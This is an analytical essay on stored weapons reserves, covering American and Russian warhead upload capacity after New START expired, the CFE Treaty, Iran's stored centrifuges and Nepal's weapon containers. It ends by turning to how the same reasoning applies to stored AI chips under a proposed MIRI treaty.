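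Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the treaty allowed only one extension and the two countries had used it in 2021. Washington did turn down an offer President Vladimir Putin made in September 2025 for both sides to keep to the main limits voluntarily for another year, without inspections.

Gatilov's claim about American readiness has better support. *After New START America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy* quotes an American statement, made just after the treaty expired, that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" that the president could order into use. The possible steps in the statement included expanding current forces. But these were options for after the limits had gone, and the statement did not give them as the reason for refusing Putin's offer.

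The reserve may still have made the refusal easier. A government with some 1,900 warheads in storage has less to fear from the end of a limit, and some American officials had wanted the option of exceeding it. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official on President Biden's National Security Council, said the country might need to deploy more weapons in the coming years and should be "fully prepared to execute" such a decision. But a year of voluntary limits would have done little to restrict this option. Most of an upload would take longer than a year, and Putin's offer covered only the treaty's numerical limits, so the United States could have kept preparing to exceed them. A wish to protect the reserve is therefore a weak explanation for turning down such a short extension.

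### Missile defence, Ukraine and China

Missile defence is Russia's longest-standing objection. It was already blocking further cuts when Péczeli wrote, because Moscow wanted a binding treaty to limit American defences and Congress would not accept one. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still lists missile defence among the apparent motives for Russia's modernization programme, along with the weakness of Russia's conventional forces and a desire for parity and prestige.

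Americans who opposed an extension also thought missile defence was central to Putin's offer. An essay published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank (NIPP, 2026), argued that he would have used an extension to obstruct Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield. It also objected that Russia could have cheated with little risk because nobody was verifying the limits.

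A Russian planner might care about return potential (the ability to reload stored warheads) mainly because of missile defence. If the United States loaded more warheads, it could target more Russian missiles before launch, leaving fewer for its interceptors to stop. Removing the reserve would reduce that danger, but it would not satisfy a government that objected to the interceptors themselves.

The war in Ukraine best explains the end of inspections and data exchanges. Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in early 2023 and said Russia would not return until the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. He also wanted French and British weapons included in future talks. In February 2026 Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said talks on strategic stability would require "far-reaching shifts" in overall American policy towards Russia. A smaller American reserve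 would not have met that condition.

Concern about China best explains the American refusal. The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control was impossible without China, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). China refused to take part because its arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Trump declined Putin's offer and called for talks that included both Russia and China. American officials who expect to face two large nuclear rivals also want to keep the reserve so that they can deploy more warheads. Russia then sees a reserve that might be intended for China but could be used against Russia.

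Russia's conduct is further evidence that the reserve was not decisive. It signed the Moscow Treaty and New START while the United States had thousands of warheads in storage, and in 2025 it offered to keep the limits for another year without asking for any of those warheads to be destroyed. Péczeli had hoped that cutting the reserve would show good faith, the kind of costly signal that Kydd described. The reserve shrank over the following decade, but relations collapsed. A larger or better publicised cut might have improved them, but it is hard to believe that it would have outweighed the war in Ukraine.

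### Stocks on one side, factories on the other

After 1991, the United States relied on stored warheads and Russia on working factories, so each had reason to fear a different kind of breakout.

Russia had to worry about a fast American upload because American missiles had more empty places and the United States had warheads in storage to fill them. Russia had fewer missiles and bombers, so it put more warheads on each. Kristensen described this policy before New START, when he expected Russia's launchers to fall well below 500, and explained it as an attempt to keep some parity with the more numerous American launchers. In the last official counts, Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 launchers (2.9 each) in September 2022, and the United States had 1,419 on 662 (2.1 each) in March 2023.

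The United States had to worry about a slower Russian build-up that could continue after the American reserve was empty. At 300 warheads a year, a rate consistent with Péczeli's estimate, Russia would have needed more than seven years to match the 2,200 strategic warheads then in that reserve. It would also have needed missiles to carry the new warheads. Péczeli therefore expected Russian production to affect the balance over 10 to 15 years, but much less in the short term.

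This difference makes a bargain difficult. A limit on stored warheads would remove most of the American insurance and leave the Russian factories alone, and closing factories would do the reverse. The two sides could limit both, but they would first have to agree how many stored warheads are equivalent to a factory that might produce 300 a year.

The contrast is less sharp than it was, because Russia can now return stored warheads to its deployed force too. Péczeli thought that Russia had little ability to raise its deployed numbers. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in storage and could increase its deployed force by up to 60 per cent. That percentage comes from a calculation published in 2023 and may be too high for the current stockpile, since 810 warheads would add only about 45 per cent to the estimated 1,796 deployed.

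### How long would an upload take?

Estimates of upload times differ partly because they measure different things. Boyd cited official planning times for preparing the reserve: six to 24 months for the readier American warheads and 24 to 60 months for the rest. Péczeli instead estimated that the United States could have more than 4,000 strategic warheads deployed within about three years.

Her figure is best read as an upper limit. At the time, the United States had about 1,900 strategic warheads deployed and 2,200 in reserve, so to pass 4,000 it would have had to return almost the entire reserve to service. It could have done that in three years only if most of the reserve was in the readier group, or if the work went faster than the planning times allowed. Today the limit is lower, at about 3,600 if every stored warhead could be used. Kristensen and colleagues count about 1,670 deployed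 strategic warheads and 1,930 in storage, and they expect several hundred of the stored ones to be retired before 2030.

The time also depends on where the warheads are going. The table combines estimates from *The Aftermath* and *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*.

| Part of the force | Possible American increase | Possible Russian increase | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |
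| Submarines | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300 | Months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Several years for a full Russian upload; no firm American estimate |

American bombers have not been on alert since 1992, but hundreds of their weapons are kept at the same bases. Kristensen and colleagues already count 300 of these as deployed, so loading them onto the bombers would add fewer weapons to the force than the table might suggest. Loading would shorten the time needed for an attack, but it would also expose the weapons to accidents and terrorist attacks.

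Submarines have to return to port in turn before crews can load more warheads. The navy would probably leave some missiles partly loaded so that a captain could fire fewer warheads at fewer targets. That is why the Federation of American Scientists considers an increase of 400 to 500 warheads more realistic than one of 800 to 900.

Land-based missiles would be the slowest to load with more warheads. About half of the 400 American missiles use a type of re-entry vehicle (the shell that protects a warhead on its way down) that would let them carry three warheads each. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* notes that some missiles would need new mountings to hold several warheads, and that it is unclear how many warheads would be available at once. The United States could also put missiles back in 50 empty silos, but this would take several years.

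These times suggest that Russia's fear of a sudden American upload is exaggerated for missiles and more reasonable for bombers. Either country could add several hundred warheads within a year, but if the other noticed, it could begin its own upload in the meantime.

### After 5 February 2026

In the first days after the treaty expired, it was unclear whether the limits still applied. Trump had said that Putin's offer "sounds like a good idea to me," but on the day New START expired he called it badly negotiated and asked for a new treaty. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, confirmed that Washington had rejected the offer. Yet Axios reported that American and Russian envoys meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to the limits. Lewis described this as a six-month handshake deal, but according to the Federation of American Scientists neither president had approved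 it. Any such deal would have run out in August.

According to Il Giornale, the American air force command responsible for nuclear bombers and land-based missiles said it was ready to put more warheads on its Minuteman III missiles and restore nuclear weapons to all its B-52s if ordered. Thirty of the 76 B-52s were then limited to conventional weapons. The air force said restoring nuclear weapons to some of them would cost only $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*).

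Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*, a Bulgarian report from February 2026, said there was no official decision to increase the force, and that Congress had permitted the B-52 conversions without requiring them or setting a timetable. For the submarines, Congress passed a law in July 2025 that set aside $62 million to reopen the sealed launch tubes after 1 March 2026. But *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an October 2026 article by a US Navy officer, still listed 20 working tubes per submarine, which suggests that the navy had not reopened the other four.

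The air force also tested a Minuteman III with two unarmed re-entry vehicles on 3 March, as Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reported. Such a test helps preserve the ability to upload warheads but does not add any to missiles in service.

Russian officials had every reason to publicise an American upload, but they spoke of one as a future possibility. Gatilov acknowledged in July that the United States was not yet officially discussing an increase in warheads. In August Ryabkov complained that Washington was keeping a free hand and was ready to exceed the old limits "at any moment," according to Interfax's *РФ сохраняет открытость для поиска политико-дипломатических путей стабилизации*. Kristensen and colleagues reported in May that the Russian government still intended to observe the limits.

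Nobody outside the two governments can be certain that both have kept to the treaty's limits. Inspections ended before the treaty did, and the State Department thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during part of 2024. Satellites can show work at silos and bomber bases, but they cannot count the warheads inside a submarine's missiles. Lewis said he would not be surprised if American submarines went back to sea with more warheads, and that the Russians would not know. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that neither country has begun a large, open build-up, but it does little to rule out extra warheads on submarines.

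Diplomacy produced little in the meantime. In September Ryabkov said there was no dialogue on strategic stability, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Russia expects US real steps toward strategic stability dialogue*. On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen for their countries' first three-way summit. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no date for this dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* added that the declaration contained no negotiating format or commitment to a new treaty.

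Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and would not force anyone to comply. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, welcomed its words about nuclear war but wanted disarmament talks. The summit at least brought China into a promised discussion with Russia and the United States, which Washington had wanted, but it did not restore the old limits on deployed warheads or create any on stored ones.

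### Is a race coming?

Many people had predicted a race. Shortly before New START expired, the Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* warned that an unrestrained arms race could follow. Christine Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a former US secretary of the army, feared that the United States would be racing both Russia and China. She thought planners would want more warheads to cover new Chinese and Russian targets, and that each addition would make the next seem necessary. By July, Ryabkov said Washington had already chosen an arms race, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026), though he was again speaking as a party to the dispute.

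The Federation of American Scientists calculated that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded every warhead it could. It considered full loading highly unlikely and thought a few quick measures followed by gradual increases were more plausible. It argued that without inspections, each government would plan for the worst.

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, doubted that Moscow wanted a race. He told NPR that Russia was short of money because of the war and cared about its arsenal mainly as a mark of equality with the United States. Dmitry Stefanovich of the Primakov Institute in Moscow did not expect a race to start the day after the treaty ended, but he thought both countries would eventually build up if they had neither limits nor negotiations.

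Earlier forecasts of Russian growth are a reason for caution. Five years ago, the American command responsible for nuclear forces predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, but Kristensen and colleagues find that the increase has not happened. In 2026 they raised their estimate of Russia's total stockpile to about 4,400 warheads, mainly because new American figures led them to revise their count of those shorter-range weapons. Comparing only the yearly totals could make this revision look like a build-up.

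The United States will also have less room to return stored warheads to its submarines unless plans change. The navy intends to replace its 14 current submarines with 12 that have 16 tubes each, which would reduce the number of tubes from the 280 now in use to 192. Howard presents this as a reason to build more submarines, so the prospect of losing room for stored warheads could itself lead to demands for new weapons.

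The months without a surge might suggest that the reserve did no harm, and supporters of reserves can argue that it helped. A government that can upload stored warheads later can wait to see what its rival does first. This argument applies Jervis's reasoning about states that can survive being cheated to a treaty that has ended. Russia could wait for the same reason, since it has its own stored warheads and working factories.

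But we would see the same quiet if both countries lacked the money, crews or time to move faster. Only nine and a half months passed between the expiry and the Shenzhen summit. If Trump had ordered an upload on the first day, technicians might have returned some of the readier warheads to service by then, but the rest of the reserve could have taken until 2031. Crews could have loaded bombers within weeks, however. Neither country is known to have done so, which suggests some restraint, although the cause could be patience, cost or fear of an accident.

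A race could also begin without the reserve. In its statement after the expiry, the United States mentioned new theatre-range weapons, meant for regional wars. According to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026), NBC reported in August that the Pentagon was studying a strategy with more emphasis on short-range nuclear weapons. France announced in March that it would strengthen its arsenal and stop publishing its size, and the Kremlin wants French and British weapons included in any future talks. If Russia responds to these forces or to Golden Dome, warhead numbers could rise even if the American reserve stays in storage. Putin has said that Russia will consider in 2027 whether to keep observing the old limits.

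## What happened to arms stored under agreements?

The United States and Russia never agreed on rules for the warheads they put in storage, and neither is known to have returned many to service. Three other agreements set rules for stored arms or equipment, and political events have since tested all three. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), member states put tanks and guns in fenced depots. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, Iran moved centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into a monitored hall. Under Nepal's 2006 peace accord, a rebel army put its weapons in locked containers.

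The outcomes differed widely. Nepal's rebels permanently gave up their stored weapons. Iran went far beyond its old enrichment capacity, mostly with newly built machines rather than stored ones. Russia sent Soviet-era armour from storage into Ukraine, much of it from depots that the CFE storage rules had never covered.

### Tanks behind a fence

The CFE Treaty's main purpose was to prevent a surprise attack in Europe. Twenty-two countries signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, in two groups that matched NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. It covered their land between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each group could keep the same amount of equipment, but only part of it could be in active units, whose troops could use it at once. The limits below come from the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993).

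| Equipment | Limit for each group | Most allowed in active units | In storage if a group used both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 3,500 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 2,700 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 |

The stored equipment counted towards the overall limit. States had to eliminate anything above that limit, usually by destroying it. They had to complete a quarter of the reduction within 16 months, 60 per cent within 28 and all of it within 40. The treaty therefore combined storage with elimination, but allowed storage only for a fixed and fairly small share of the arms.

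A "designated permanent storage site" needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment. It could not contain a firing range, a training area or a combat unit, and only guards, operators and maintenance staff could be based there. The owner had to give every other member the site's coordinates and the number of each type of vehicle inside. The treaty counted equipment stored anywhere else, such as tanks in an ordinary depot, as active.

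The owner controlled access to its storage sites. To remove equipment, it had to notify the other parties 42 days ahead, say where the equipment was going and why, and return it within 42 days. Each group could have no more than 550 tanks, 1,000 armoured vehicles and 300 artillery pieces out at once. A group with 16,500 active tanks could therefore add about 3 per cent to them under this rule, or 21 per cent if it broke the treaty and emptied its storage sites.

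A smaller exception let an owner remove items for repair without telling anyone, up to ten of each category from a site or about a tenth of the site's holdings, whichever was fewer. From a store of 3,500 tanks, an owner could remove at most about 350 more this way, and far fewer if the tanks were concentrated at a few large sites. Even if a group used both allowances in full, it would have had at most about 5 per cent more tanks outside its storage sites than its active limit allowed.

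According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, the members monitored one another through on-site inspections, challenge inspections and satellites, and observed the destruction of weapons. This monitoring could not stop a convoy from leaving a depot, but it was meant to give the other side several weeks' warning or, if the owner gave no notice, clear evidence of a violation.

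### What the Soviet army moved beyond the Urals

The treaty did not cover equipment east of the Urals, so inspectors could not count it and nobody had to destroy it. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces out of the treaty area, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That was more than the 34,665 pieces the whole eastern group later had to eliminate.

Western governments realised what this meant on 18 November 1990, the day before the ceremony in Paris, when delegates presented their military data in Vienna. The Soviet figures were far lower than those Moscow had given in 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials told President George H. W. Bush that the gap was between 20,000 and 40,000 items. The number of Soviet units and sites open to inspection had also fallen from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, although a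 Soviet ambassador had told other diplomats in October to expect 1,600.

Soviet diplomats replied that they had hidden nothing. Their army had been withdrawing from central Europe for two years. It had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to units in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. The chief of the Soviet General Staff had described many of these movements at a Pentagon press conference in October, and the foreign minister had sent the Americans a detailed letter.

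A congressional account in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* attributed the withdrawals partly to Soviet unilateral cuts and agreements with Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and partly to a wish to avoid the treaty's destruction requirements. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks in the treaty area and later accepted a limit of 13,150, so it had to eliminate about 7,500. If the 8,000 tanks sent east had stayed, it would have had to eliminate about twice as many.

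The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* notes that the move broke no international commitment, though NATO thought it violated the spirit of the talks. A second Soviet step caused a sharper legal dispute. The army had reassigned three divisions to the naval infantry and set up new coastal defence units, then claimed that their equipment was exempt because it belonged to the navy. Moscow later put the equipment at 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in February that the United States would not submit the treaty for ratification until the Soviets complied with it.

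They settled the dispute on 14 June 1991. In a legally binding statement, the Soviet government agreed to count the naval equipment within its limits and to cut its holdings by the same amount. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Appendix B*, it separately pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. This minimum of 14,500 items was a quarter of the number it had moved there. It could choose any equipment of those types beyond the Urals, so it could scrap old tanks and keep newer ones that had come from Europe.

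Moscow promised to report the location and quantity of the remaining equipment, and to store tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery separately. A depot that held only tanks could not have equipped a complete division. The Federation of American Scientists' *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* also records a promise not to use the withdrawn equipment for a strategic reserve or store it in a way that would allow its rapid return to the treaty area. Other countries had no right to inspect the stored equipment.

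The United States and its allies eventually confirmed that Russia had finished the promised destruction. The transfer had delayed ratification, but the parties settled the dispute only about seven months after the data exchange. The treaty did not enter into force until November 1992 because the Soviet Union collapsed and its successor states had to divide its rights and obligations. The large, badly explained reserve had caused serious distrust, as critics of reserves would expect, but negotiators restored enough trust to save the agreement.

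### The old armour in Ukraine

Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and formally left in November 2023. By then it had been fighting its full-scale war in Ukraine for almost two years and had taken thousands of old tanks and other armoured vehicles out of storage to replace its losses. Some were T-62s, a model from the 1960s, and others were T-54s and T-55s, whose design dates from just after the Second World War.

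Most of the armour needed repairs before Russia could send it to Ukraine. Some vehicles had stood in the open for decades, and others had lost engines, sights or electronics to thieves or to repair crews looking for parts. Factories had to strip some vehicles to restore others. The rate at which armour reached the front therefore depended on the capacity of repair plants, and deliveries continued for years as the depots emptied. The CFE Treaty allowed states to remove tanks from storage sites after 42 days' notice, but many of the tanks Russia sent took far longer to prepare.

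Nobody knows how many of these vehicles had crossed the Urals before November 1990. Several of the largest depots were in Siberia and the Russian Far East, where the Soviet army had sent equipment from Europe. But those depots also held vehicles that had always been in Asia, and satellite photographs of stored tanks do not show where each one was in 1989. Russia also drew on depots west of the Urals. The transfer almost certainly left Russia with more old armour than it would otherwise have had, but it is not known how much of that surplus reached the battlefield.

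Russia invaded in February 2022 with its active units, and its stored armour became important only after those units had lost many of their vehicles. The reserve let Russia keep fighting after losses that new production alone could not have replaced, but it did not provide the surprise advantage at the start that is feared in a breakout. Ukraine also restored Soviet-era tanks from its own stores, so stored armour helped the defender as well as the attacker.

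The CFE rules addressed the danger of a short-notice offensive across central Europe, and 42 days' warning is useful against that. It does little about a war that lasts for years, because each side has time to repair the equipment it has kept. In a long war, the total number of vehicles a country can restore matters more than how soon the first one leaves the depot.

### Iran's stored centrifuges

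Under the 2015 deal, Iran reduced its ability to make bomb material in return for relief from sanctions. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, which raises the share of the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. *Beyond the IR-1*, published by Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, reports that Iran had installed more than 18,000 of its basic centrifuge, the IR-1, by November 2013. The deal allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium with 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz, its main enrichment site. Another 1,044 stayed in place at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, but Iran was not allowed to enrich uranium with them.

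Iran stored its remaining IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, along with about a thousand of the more powerful IR-2m model. It still owned them and kept them on its own territory, where SIPRI describes them as under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Iran could lawfully draw on the store for routine replacement of failed IR-1s, so inspectors had to check that each machine removed was replacing a broken one.

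Technicians moved the centrifuges from Hall A to Hall B of the same plant. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reports that they removed 4,112 IR-1s in about four weeks, an average of 147 a day. Reinstalling Iran's roughly 12,000 stored IR-1s at that rate would have taken about 12 weeks. Reinstallation is slower than removal, because technicians must connect each machine to pipes and pumps and test it under vacuum, but the calculation shows that storing the machines in the next hall was a weak barrier to reuse.

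Iran handled its plutonium route differently. The spent fuel from a nearly complete reactor at Arak would have contained enough plutonium for weapons. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Iran removed the reactor's core vessel, or calandria, and filled it with concrete. A calandria is a tank with channels for the fuel, and it cannot work if they are blocked. Iran kept the vessel (IAEA, 2020), but it was no longer a usable reserve.

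### After the United States left the deal

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about a year, then exceeded them in stages. The 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow were among the first to return to prohibited work. They had never gone into storage, so Iran only had to feed uranium into them again, which it did in November 2019.

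Iran probably turned next to its stored centrifuges. By early 2021 it was running 348 IR-2m centrifuges in the main hall at Natanz and installing as many again, according to the Arms Control Association. It had stored about a thousand of this type under the deal, so it did not have to build new ones for these first groups. Iran also brought some stored IR-1s back into use, as spares and to expand its output.

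Newly built machines mattered far more in the long run than stored ones. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law calling for 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges and 1,000 of the even more powerful IR-6 to be in place within a year. By August 2024 Iran had nearly 10,600 advanced centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024). Even if these included every stored IR-2m, about nine in ten came from elsewhere, mostly from new production.

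The gap in enrichment capacity is wider. An advanced centrifuge does several times the work of an IR-1. If the average was four times, the 10,600 machines could do the work of about 42,000 IR-1s, more than three times as many as Iran had put in storage. If every stored machine had been destroyed in 2016, Iran would have had fewer spares and taken its first steps after 2019 more slowly, but it could still have built most of the capacity it had in 2024.

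A fairer test of stored centrifuges would be a case in which Iran could not make new ones. The deal provided for 20 years of monitoring of rotors and bellows, the hardest centrifuge parts to make, and of the equipment used to make them. This was sensible because a factory can keep producing centrifuges beyond the fixed number in storage. Iran stopped this monitoring in February 2021. The IAEA then lost track of how many parts Iran was making, and could count new centrifuges only when they appeared at a plant that inspectors still visited.

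The Arak vessel remained unusable throughout. Iran continued to make heavy water, which this type of reactor needs, and its stock passed the permitted 130 tonnes in November 2019, but Iran did not start the reactor. Unlike seals and cameras, the concrete in the vessel remained effective after the politics changed and did not depend on anyone's permission to inspect.

Filling the reactor's tubes with concrete may have been less final than it looked. In January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought a second set of tubes before it filled the first. If he was telling the truth, Iran had kept a reserve that inspectors had not counted. But he was speaking to an audience that resented the deal, and he had reason to make the concession sound smaller.

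Iran also had less reason to restore Arak than Natanz. The deal gave Iran help redesigning the reactor to produce much less plutonium, and enrichment already offered a faster way to make bomb material. The concrete has stayed in the vessel, which is good evidence that destruction is hard to undo, but Iran might have tried to restore the vessel if plutonium had been its only option.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz and Fordow, and Israel hit the unfinished reactor at Arak. At the beginning of 2026 inspectors had not returned to the bombed enrichment plants. No outsider could say how many centrifuges had survived, whether they were new or had been in storage, or how many unused parts Iran had elsewhere. The attacks destroyed much more equipment than the deal had put in storage, but they also ended the inspectors' remaining ability to count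 what remained.

### Nepal's weapons containers

Nepal's government and Maoist rebels ended a ten-year civil war in November 2006. Under their accord, the Maoists agreed to store their weapons in the camps where their fighters would live, while the army stored an equal number of its own. The accord did not require the Maoists to disarm, according to *Disarmament*, an entry in the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame database of peace agreements.

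The United Nations supplied the containers and one lock for each. IRIN (2006), a United Nations news service, reported that the Maoists would hold the key at each of the seven main camps. A commander could have retrieved the weapons within minutes, and the people trained to use them lived nearby. Of the three agreements, this one put the weakest physical barrier between the owner and its arms.

Nepal's army weapons went into 14 containers at Chhauni Barracks in Kathmandu, according to a United Nations (UN) statement reprinted by RAOnline (2007), a website on Nepal. Seventy staff registered the weapons one by one and put a barcode on each. Monitors stayed at the barracks around the clock, supported by surveillance cameras. The UN stressed that the arrangements for the Maoist weapons were identical.

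Equal treatment mattered because the Maoists did not regard themselves as defeated. They could describe storage as a mutual arrangement between two armies, whereas handing over their guns would have looked like surrender. The arrangement was less equal militarily than it appeared, because the army stored only as many weapons as the Maoists did and kept the rest of its much larger arsenal in service.

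That imbalance may have made the open containers safer. Both sides could have rearmed quickly, but neither could expect to gain much by going first. If the Maoists had broken the locks, the monitors would have seen them, and they would have faced an army that was still armed. The army would have gained little from reopening its own containers.

Nepal's Maoists registered about 3,500 weapons, while the United Nations verified more than 19,000 people as members of their army. Many fighters had never had a modern gun, and some weapons had been lost or were homemade, but critics suspected that the Maoists had kept others back. The monitors could confirm only the weapons in the containers. The same weakness undermined confidence in the Soviet figures and in the count of Iran's centrifuge parts.

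### Why the Maoists gave up the keys

The peace process went through several crises in the following years. The Maoists became the largest party in the 2008 elections, and their leader, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, became prime minister. He resigned in May 2009 in a dispute over his attempt to dismiss the army chief. The main parties could not agree on how many former fighters should join the army and repeatedly missed their own deadlines. When the United Nations mission closed on 15 January 2011, they had not settled the question, and the weapons were still in their containers.

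A committee of the Nepali parties took over the monitoring. In August 2011 another Maoist, Baburam Bhattarai, became prime minister, and his party soon handed the committee the keys. That November the main parties agreed that some fighters could join the army and that the others would receive money to return to civilian life. The army took control of the camps and containers in April 2012. Most fighters chose the money, and only about 1,400 joined the army.

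Storage made this easier by postponing the hardest demand, that the Maoists surrender their weapons. In 2006 they did not know whether the elections would be held, whether the king would lose his power or whether the army would obey a civilian government that included them. If the accord had required surrender then, they might well have refused. By 2011 they had won an election, Nepal had abolished its monarchy and one of their own leaders headed the government, so they had much less need of the weapons as insurance.

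In exchange, Maoist fighters could get a military career or a cash payment, and the party could shed the cost and embarrassment of keeping an army in camps. The containers alone would not have produced this outcome, but they kept the weapons out of use for five years while politicians worked out a settlement that made the weapons unnecessary.

Of the three cases, Nepal is the best evidence that a reserve can lead to deeper cuts. It supports using a reserve as a temporary stage, which Harald Müller was willing to consider for nuclear weapons. But in Nepal, one side's soldiers could join the other's army, under a government that both sides had helped to elect. Rival states such as the United States and Russia don't have that option.

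### What made the difference

| Question | CFE Treaty | Iran deal | Nepal accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went into storage? | Tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery | About 13,000 centrifuges | Rebel weapons and an equal number from the army |
| Who controlled access? | The owner | The owner, with IAEA monitoring | The owner, which held the key |
| Who watched? | Other members of the treaty | The IAEA | The United Nations, then a committee of Nepali parties |
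| How fast could it return? | 42 days' notice; years for much of Russia's old armour | Weeks to months | Minutes |
| What changed politically? | Russia left the treaty and invaded Ukraine | The United States left the deal | The rebels entered government |
| What happened in the end? | Russia used old armour, much of it from outside the treaty's rules | Some machines returned, but new ones mattered more | The state took the weapons |

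The owner could reach the stored equipment in all three cases, so control of the keys cannot explain why the results differed. How quickly the owner could rearm does not explain it either, because the Maoists could have rearmed fastest and never did, while Russia restored old tanks even though the work took years. These physical barriers might have mattered more in a sudden crisis, but the decisive political changes took months or years in each case.

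The choice of inspector also explains less than one might expect. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and distinguished inspections by the parties themselves from those by a new or existing organisation. It found that continuous monitoring with cameras was much more common among institutional inspectors. The CFE members inspected one another, while Iran and Nepal relied on existing international bodies, which used cameras to monitor continuously. Yet Iran and Nepal had opposite outcomes, and in both countries the outside monitors lost their role before the outcome was settled.

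The owners' aims after the political change explain the outcomes better. The Maoists had gained a share of power and no longer needed their weapons. Iran had lost the sanctions relief it bargained for, so it had less reason to keep its side of the deal and could use a growing enrichment programme as leverage. Russia had chosen to fight a long war and was losing tanks faster than it could build them. One of the six conditions that decide how dangerous a reserve is, the prize for being first, was small in Nepal, but none of the six covers how an owner's needs may change over a decade or more.

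The equipment that mattered most was also often outside the rules. Soviet armour beyond the Urals was exempt from inspection, and new centrifuges soon outnumbered the advanced ones stored at Natanz. Anyone who looked only at the declared reserve would have missed much of what each country could later use. The monitored equipment did less harm than critics might have feared, which weakens the case against monitored storage. But there is also less reason to rely on such storage, because an owner can follow every storage rule while building up its strength elsewhere.

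How long the equipment was stored also mattered. Nepal's containers had to last through about five years of political trouble, and Soviet armour stood in depots for more than 30 years. Storage with no end date is exposed to every later change of leader and policy. But equipment decays, so the threat from an abandoned depot may shrink even if relations get worse.

These cases cannot show how often stored arms return to use. They are well documented and ended differently, which makes them useful for studying causes but unrepresentative of storage agreements in general. Even in a random sample, one permanent disposal in three cases would be statistically compatible with a true disposal rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. The cases also coincided with other events, including the collapse of the Soviet Union, a war and a peace settlement, whose effects nobody can cleanly separate from those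 of the storage rules.

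## Does the reasoning hold for stored AI chips?

A stored AI chip is more like one of Iran's centrifuges than a warhead. Both are machines that can make something dangerous but also have lawful uses, and an owner can misuse either only by running it for long enough. The arguments about nuclear reserves therefore apply only partly to chips, and how far they apply depends mostly on what governments fear. A matching reserve of chips may deter cheating if the fear is that a rival will dominate them with a powerful AI. But if they fear an AI that nobody can control, a country that used its reserve to respond to cheating would add to the danger.

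### What the draft treaty does with surplus chips

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of *superintelligence*, AI that is much better than people at every mental task. They are prepared for the halt to last decades, until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely.

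The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need none. The draft caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP.

Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners keep their chips. A large data centre can stay where it is, with inspectors and cameras on site, while the owner of a small cluster may have to move it to a bigger building and use it remotely. The chips can go on running existing models, which requires much less communication between chips than training does, so slow network cables would hinder training but still let the chips run those models.

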